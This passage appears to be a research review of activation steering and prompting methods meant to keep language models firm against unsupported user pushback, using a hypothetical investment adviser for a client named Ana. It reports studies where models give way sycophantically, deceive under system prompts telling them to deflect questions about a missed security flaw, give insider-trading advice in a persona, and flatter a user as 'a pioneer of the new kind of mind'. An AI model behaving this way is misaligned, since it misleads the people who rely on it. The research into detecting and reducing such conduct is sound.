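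In a separate test at the same strength, agreement fell from about 93% to 9% on the sycophantic topics and from about 96% to 72% on correct facts. Those are drops of roughly 5 and 2 in log-odds, so the vector did not shift both by the same amount. How readily the model accepted both positions on a topic predicted how much steering would change its answers, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. One exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model agreed with both sides but steering had much less effect than predicted.

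Disagreeing with a user isn't always the more cautious response. If Ana herself suggested a diversified fund, a vector like Buchan's could make the adviser argue against it. The vector could also make the adviser reject her plan to buy the chipmaker, so a developer who tested only that plan might conclude that the vector had made the adviser more cautious.

### The cost of firmness

Ma and colleagues tested whether making a model firmer also makes it harder to correct. They challenged its right answers by suggesting a wrong one without evidence, and its wrong answers by giving it a reference note that supported the right one. They did this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, before and after training the models to keep correct answers under pressure.

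On a set of fact-checking questions, this training made Llama-3.1-8B give way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model accept valid corrections about 50 points less often. After training, models gave way to unsupported pushback less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also accepted a reference note less often in at least one of two forms. Training on both goals together worked better, but in 7 of the 16 combinations one measure still improved while another got worse.

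The two forms presented the same note either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. Even before any training, every model was less likely to correct itself when the note appeared as the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B accepted 53.7% of corrections from a reference note and 40.0% of those from the user. A model that becomes firm against Ana's insistence could therefore also discount the facts she provides about her own finances.

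Ma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations. They found one direction for how pressure changes an activation and another for how evidence changes it, and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Averaged over the layers, the cosine ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across the 16 combinations. With a cosine of 0.6, pushing an activation back by 1 unit along the pressure direction also pushes it back by 0.6 units along the evidence direction.

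Removing the shared part should solve this, at least in theory. If p is the pressure direction and e is the evidence direction, both of length one, and c is the cosine between them, the corrected vector is

p′ = p − c·e

This vector has no component along e, and its length is √(1 − c²), so less remains to steer with as the two directions overlap more. The vector keeps 80% of its length when c is 0.6 and 54% when c is 0.84.

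The correction helped a little. The researchers tried 36 combinations of model, steering location and goal on one set of questions. They counted a result as selective if the model did not yield more often to unsupported pushback and accepted more evidence in both forms. The number of selective results rose from 5 to 10. But the test had only 120 questions, so one more corrected answer in each form could be enough to make a result count as selective, and Qwen3-8B's one selective result was about that small.

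The cosines may also overstate how similar pressure and evidence are. Ma and colleagues found each direction by comparing conversations with and without a further message, so both directions include whatever changes when any message arrives. Aamir and Bin Adil found directions the same way for their four kinds of objection, and these had cosines of 0.64 to 0.88 with one another, partly because of length and format. The loss of openness after training is stronger evidence of a link because it doesn't depend on these directions.

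Steering can also fail to make a model firmer. Shapira and colleagues compared it with two system prompts, one asking the model to reflect and the other telling it to stand its ground. The table shows the percentage of factual questions on which the models gave way.

| Model and kind of pressure | No change | Steering | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pushback after an answer | 84.7 | 83.2 | 25.1 | 46.7 |
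| Llama-3.1-8B, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 85.3 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pushback after an answer | 38.1 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user gives an argument | 72.1 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

Steering had little effect in any row. The reflective prompt worked well against simple pushback on Llama, but neither prompt did much when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer. Both steering and the reflective prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of trivia questions, from 62.4% to 21.6% with steering and to 37.2% with the prompt.

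Shapira and colleagues also tested moral judgments, which are closer to values. Without any intervention, Llama reversed its judgment after pressure from the user in 33% of cases. The prompts lowered this to 18% and 14%, but steering with a vector meant to prevent deference on facts doubled it to 66%.

### Turning down pressure and turning up evidence

A vector that makes a model resist every message would make it resist news about Ana's savings as well as her insistence. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by treating parts of the same message differently. Their method, SPAE, first prompts the model to copy out any words that merely assert an answer and, separately, any relevant information. While the model writes its reply, SPAE reduces the model's attention to the assertion and increases its attention to the information. The method uses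 no steering vector and does not change the model's weights.

Suppose that a passage of text receives a share s of the model's attention. If the software multiplies the weight on that passage by λ and rescales the total to 1, the new share is

s′ = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

SPAE usually sets λ at about 0.3 for pressure. If the user's claim had 40% of the attention and the evidence had 20%, the claim would fall to about 17% and the evidence would rise to 28%. The software then raises the evidence's share by up to 50 points, to a maximum of 70%, which it would reach in this example. Some of the models have layers that use another form of attention, where the software adjusts how strongly each word enters the model's running memory.

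In one test question, the researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built. Without any context, it answered 1995. They then gave it a passage altered to support 1987, while a user insisted that a professor had said 2010. The model answered 2010 without SPAE and September 1987 with it. The second answer counts as correct on the benchmark.

He and colleagues measure selectivity, the percentage of cases in which the model follows the evidence minus the percentage in which it follows the user's unsupported claim. In single-message tests on Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE raised selectivity from 26 to 54. The model followed the claim in 6.0% of cases, down from 24.5%, and the evidence in 60.2%, up from 50.5%. When the software altered the attention to randomly chosen words instead, selectivity fell to 12, so the benefit depends on finding the right words.

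A two-turn test is closer to pushback. The model first answers a question correctly, and the user's next message contains a claim, a piece of evidence or both. The researchers compared SPAE with a prompt that tells the model to follow any information provided and not to treat people's beliefs as evidence. They also tested steering attention heads, following Genadi and colleagues, and the corrected vectors of Ma and colleagues. The table shows each method's selectivity.

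| Model | No change | Prompt | Head steering | Corrected vectors | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.0 | 38.4 | 20.9 | 29.5 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 39.0 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.4 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 37.2 | 56.5 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.4 | 69.1 | 38.2 | 41.1 | 74.5 |

SPAE did best on all five models, but the prompt provided much of the same benefit. On Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model, the prompt alone achieved 85% of SPAE's gain, and the remaining 5-point difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested SPAE and the prompt together. Head steering and the corrected vectors barely helped, but the comparison may understate what they can do, because He and colleagues chose the head-steering settings on one model and reused them on the others, and had to rebuild the corrected vectors from the published description.

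Applying SPAE too strongly can also lower accuracy when the user is right. When the researchers completely removed the user's claim from the model's attention, Qwen3.5-9B followed wrong claims in only 1.9% of cases, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. With the usual setting, accuracy did not fall. SPAE also did little to stop the model from sticking to its original answer. When a message claimed one answer but gave evidence for another, Qwen3.5-9B kept its original answer about a quarter of the time, with or without SPAE.

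The method doesn't check whether the evidence is true, and the benchmark rewards the model for following even a false passage. A user could exploit this by giving an investment adviser an invented report about the chipmaker. SPAE would probably treat Ana's demand to be told to buy as pressure and her news about the bonds as information, as a developer would want. But it might also amplify her argument that shares beat cash over several decades, making the adviser more likely to accept a risky purchase that the argument doesn't justify.

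### What would count as success?

Steering succeeds if the model gives way to unsupported pressure less often and still changes its position at least as often when it has good reason to. Suppose an unsteered adviser gives way to insistence in 40 of 100 conversations and changes its advice in 80 of 100 after hearing about Ana's $960,000 in bonds. One steering vector lowers these figures to 10 and 30, which makes the adviser firmer but reduces its selectivity, the difference between the two figures, from 40 to 20. Another vector lowers them to 25 and 78, which raises selectivity to 53 and leaves the adviser almost as open to relevant facts as before.

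Selectivity is useful because a model scores 0 if it never changes its answer or if it changes it after every message. However, selectivity can rise even when resistance to pressure gets worse. On Qwen3.5-9B, an older method of redirecting attention raised it from 26.1 to 27.5. The model followed evidence more often, but it also followed unsupported claims in 30.8% of cases, up from 24.5%. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model follows evidence and how often it follows unsupported claims.

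DuET-PD and PERSIST already test both whether models resist pushback and whether they change their position when given good reason. A test of a steered value such as caution should also include conversations in which the user agrees with the value, to check whether steering has made the model contrary instead of more cautious.

Some arguments, such as Ana's about her long horizon, justify only part of what the user wants. Nearly all of these experiments score an answer as either kept or changed, so they can't show whether a steered model would revise its answer only as far as the argument justifies.

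## Does steering only when the model strays work better than constant steering?

Threshold steering, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the steering vector falls below a set level, usually damages a model's text less than constant steering does, but it doesn't reliably produce a stronger trait. No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods when a user argues for the opposite of the steered value.

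### Three ways to correct a reading

Suppose that v is a steering vector of length one and that ρ is an activation's reading along it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, introduce two methods that act only when ρ is below a boundary m. One moves the reading to a target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

The other mirrors the reading across the boundary:

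h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

When α is 1, the reading ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. A larger α pushes it further.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a method called activation capping. Despite its name, it sets a minimum, τ:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − ρ)v

*DIAL*'s adapter makes the same kind of change as capping, but it calculates a new direction and minimum for each token, whereas capping keeps both fixed. Steering to a target also becomes capping if the target is the boundary, as does mirroring if α is 0.5.

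The table shows where three readings end up if the boundary is 0, the target is 2, α is 1 and the cap is 0. Constant steering adds 2 to every reading.

| Reading before steering | Constant | Target | Mirroring | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Constant steering raises the first reading to 4, although it was already on target, and leaves the last one below the boundary. The threshold methods don't change the first reading and push hardest on the last. If each of Ana's objections lowered her adviser's reading a little more, a constant push would eventually be too small to correct it, but a push that grows with the deviation could still be large enough. In the log-odds account, threshold steering sets a minimum instead of adding a fixed amount.

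A floor would also keep good reasons from changing the advice. Under constant steering, a strong enough reason, such as Ana's news about her $960,000 in bonds, can still change it. If the reading fully controlled the advice, an adviser steered to a target of 2 would stay cautious whatever she told it.

The reading doesn't fully control the advice, because the floor applies only at the steered layer. Later layers draw on the conversation again and can bring back some of the user's influence. Lu and colleagues found they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

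Threshold steering can also be very strong once it starts. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues set α to 4 when mirroring, which would move a reading of −1 to 7. Their target was 36 standard deviations above the average reading for honest replies, although they calculated the standard deviation from whole-reply averages, which vary less than readings for single tokens.

Control theory suggests another problem would arise if software corrected each reply based on the error in the previous one. Suppose Ana's pressure alone would keep the reading 3 points below its target, and the software raises the reading by half of the last gap it measured. The gap settles at 2 points, because half of that is a push of 1, which reduces the original 3 to 2. If the software added the whole gap, the reading would swing between 3 points below the target and the target itself. The software could remove the gap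 over time by adding half of each new gap to its existing push.

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for steering from one layer to the next. Common steering methods leave a lasting error if something keeps disturbing the activations. Adding a term that accumulates past errors removes this lasting error, and adding another that responds to how fast the error changes reduces overshoot. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same kind of controller over time to models that operate robots. A controller that adjusts steering from turn to turn might suit long conversations, but neither paper tests one against a user who objects.

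### Honesty and compassion under hostile instructions

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could restore honesty and compassion in models whose system prompts told them to be dishonest or dismissive. In one honesty scenario, the system prompt said the model had missed a security flaw in a code review and told it to deflect questions. The user then asked about the review.

To find the honesty vector, the researchers collected honest and dishonest replies to 50 such scenarios and trained a simple classifier to separate their activations. The classifier gave them the vector's direction and the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. They built the compassion vector the same way. A second model then scored new replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. The table shows the results for single replies with every token steered, including those in the system prompt.

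| Model and trait | Hostile prompt alone | Constant | Target | Mirroring | Good prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 | 94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 | 83 |

All three methods recovered much of each trait, but neither threshold method consistently outperformed constant steering. On Qwen, constant steering restored honesty much better than either threshold method. The threshold methods did better only on Qwen's compassion.

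Steering only the reply worked less well. On Llama, honesty reached only 38 with constant steering and 42 with either threshold method. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to write. Steering Ana's messages might likewise weaken the influence of her objections on the reply, but also that of relevant facts about her finances.

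The researchers then ran longer conversations. In 20 honesty scenarios, a simulated user spent five turns asking about different parts of a failure, such as an employee publishing a live access key, and pressed harder whenever the model left something out. In 40 compassion conversations, an emotionally distressed user sought support over ten turns. With all three methods, Llama kept the intended trait to the end. Constant steering led to the most repetition in both tests, and the text became less coherent over the compassion conversations. The threshold methods kept the text coherent.

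These conversations are not evidence that a steered value withstands user pushback, because the system prompt opposed the steering and the user never argued against honesty. The user pressed for full disclosure, so a model that simply deferred to the user would also have become more honest. Similarly, a distressed user who wants support pushes a model toward compassion, whereas Ana pushes her adviser away from the steered value.

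Herbster and colleagues also used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. On Llama, the share of honest answers was 53.6% without steering, 75.5% with mirroring, 77.1% with constant steering and 81.2% with target steering. On Qwen, the three methods scored within 3 points of one another. The test applies pressure in a single prompt, with no further turns of argument.

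Threshold steering's clearest advantage is that it usually preserves the model's other abilities. In a separate test, the researchers steered Llama away from insults and had a judge compare its answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's. If the judge preferred the steered answers 50% of the time, steering had caused no loss. The rate was only about 6% with constant steering strong enough to restore civility, and 44% to 53% with the threshold methods.

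That advantage disappears if the boundary is in the wrong place. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 82.2% without steering. Steering toward honesty lowered this by about 3 points with mirroring, 13 with constant steering and 16 with target steering. Many neutral tokens had readings below or close to the honesty boundary, so target steering often moved them to the distant target even though nothing was dishonest. On Qwen, target steering lowered the score by less than 1 point.

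In a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors lie to the other players to win, Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors toward honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirroring. The researchers left out constant steering because it might make the impostors play badly, but target steering had lowered the MMLU score of the same model, Llama, by more than constant steering had. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore reflect worse play rather than greater honesty.

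### Repetition can look like firmness

A steered model can appear to hold its position because it is stuck repeating itself. Suppose Ana raises a new point in each message and her adviser always replies, "A broad index fund is the safer choice." A grader that scores each reply separately for caution and coherence would count every reply as firm.

To measure repetition, Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn, and also counted four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts tend to rise as a conversation goes on, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to match. The researchers therefore compared them with counts from unsteered conversations.

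In Llama's honesty conversations, constant steering preserved coherence but led to the most repetition across turns. In the compassion conversations, it also made the model repeat itself within replies. Repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to 18% of the reply over ten turns. They rose less with target steering and stayed stable with mirroring.

Mirroring's advantage may come partly from its weaker effect, since it restored less honesty than the other methods on single replies. Comparing constant and target steering is more informative because they restored honesty about equally well on Llama, at 75 and 77, but target steering led to less repetition. Target steering also kept the activations much closer to their normal range, which may partly explain this, although Herbster and colleagues did not test whether cache contamination contributed.

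If Ana repeats the same demand, a sound adviser may repeat the same recommendation. A test of pushback should therefore include messages with new content and check whether each reply addresses it. When Ana brings up her long horizon, for example, the adviser should say how it affects her plan. If the adviser just repeats its first answer, it hasn't shown that its caution holds up against a new argument.

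### Holding a model to its ordinary character

Lu and colleagues used threshold steering to keep models close to the character of a helpful assistant. They had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also answer the same questions without a role. The average difference in activations between the two sets of answers gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A higher reading on this axis means the model is closer to its default character and further from playing another role.

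The researchers then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. The model under test had no system prompt. Coding conversations kept the models near their default character, but therapy-like conversations with vulnerable users and philosophical discussions of AI moved all three models away from it, without any deliberate attempt to change it.

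Some of the messages that moved the models were pushback, such as one user's complaint that the model was "still hedging" about its own nature. Across all subjects, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading moved from one reply to the next. A single message may therefore matter more than pressure built up over many turns, though later messages also depend on earlier ones.

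To stabilise the models, Lu and colleagues capped eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, setting the minimum at the 25th percentile of readings from the models' earlier role-playing and default answers. They then tested the models on 1,100 prompts that assigned a character likely to give harmful help and then asked for that help. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

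Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies at least 65% of the time on every model, so even after a 60% reduction, more than a quarter would still have done so. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new prompts. The capping tests did not include constant steering, so they can't show whether the benefit came from acting only below a threshold.

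One of the study's example conversations comes close to testing whether a disposition holds up against a persistent user. The user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern-matching program and kept rejecting its cautious answers. Without capping, Qwen gradually stopped hedging and eventually told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour.

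This is direct evidence about user pushback, but it comes from a single conversation. The replay also kept the user's words fixed, whereas a real user might have changed tactics after meeting more resistance. In similar conversations with distressed users, the capped models still offered support but encouraged them to seek help from other people.

In another example, similar to Ana's attempt to turn her adviser into a bold trader, a user told Qwen to play a broker who arranged insider trading. Without capping, the reading on the Assistant Axis fell sharply and Qwen gave unethical advice. When its activations were capped, Qwen still accepted the role but refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. Even without capping, ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the reading back up, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of its attempts.

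Capping along this axis might help an adviser keep its ordinary character, but that character isn't necessarily cautious. The adviser could still politely recommend the chipmaker after Ana had insisted several times. To keep the adviser cautious, a developer would need to set a minimum along a caution vector, which Lu and colleagues did not test.

### Does the timing explain the benefit?

A prompt-based experiment suggests that the timing of a correction may matter less than its content. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested reminders that restated a model's full persona. In one condition, the model received three reminders on a fixed schedule, and in another, it received one only when a measure of drift crossed a threshold. The persona score fell by about 13 points in both conditions, over 200 conversations each.

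Changing what the prompts said had a much larger effect. Reminders that restated the whole persona or asked the model to reflect slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%. Instructions about specific behaviours, again given only after the score crossed the threshold, slowed it by 87%. These were prompts, so the result may not carry over to steering, but it is a reason not to credit the threshold for all of an adaptive method's gains.

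The choice of direction can matter more than the choice of method in steering too. Xenos and colleagues tested several methods in 20-turn topic conversations, including Linear-AcT, which bases its change on the model's current activation. Its share of fluent, on-topic replies fell from 52% to 37%. It held up better than contrastive activation addition, which uses an unfiltered constant vector, but the researchers' filtered constant vector did far better than both. A developer might therefore gain more from a cleaner caution vector than from a threshold, but nobody has tested the filtered vector with and without a threshold.

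### Where a threshold can fail

Threshold steering requires access to a model's activations, so a company running an open model or the developer of a closed one can install it, but a customer using an ordinary text interface cannot. Herbster and colleagues found that Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering, so speed is not an obstacle. But the best layer to steer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so a developer has to repeat the search for each new model.

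The developer also has to choose the threshold before knowing what users will write. A low threshold may let the adviser recommend the chipmaker before any correction begins, while a high one makes the software correct ordinary replies. Lu and colleagues set their threshold close to the default assistant's average reading. If the readings were spread evenly around that average, about half would have fallen below the threshold, though many only slightly. Capping would then have slightly changed many normal replies, rather than only those that clearly strayed.

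Angry or emotional messages could shift the readings for reasons unrelated to caution, so a boundary that separates cautious from reckless replies in calm conversations might be too high or too low when the user is upset. A developer could check this by also recording the readings in control conversations where Ana is angry about something else.

One direction may also fail to cover everything a value involves. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial data, which made 40.7% of its replies to unrelated questions misaligned, and then applied their honesty vector. Honesty on MASK rose above its original level, but target steering still left 24.2% of the replies misaligned, and mirroring left 20.8%.

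Ana could exploit a similar gap without making her adviser sound less cautious. She might argue that inflation makes cash dangerous and that a leading chipmaker is the safest place for her savings. If the adviser accepted this, it could recommend the shares in cautious language while its reading stayed above the threshold, so the software would not correct it.
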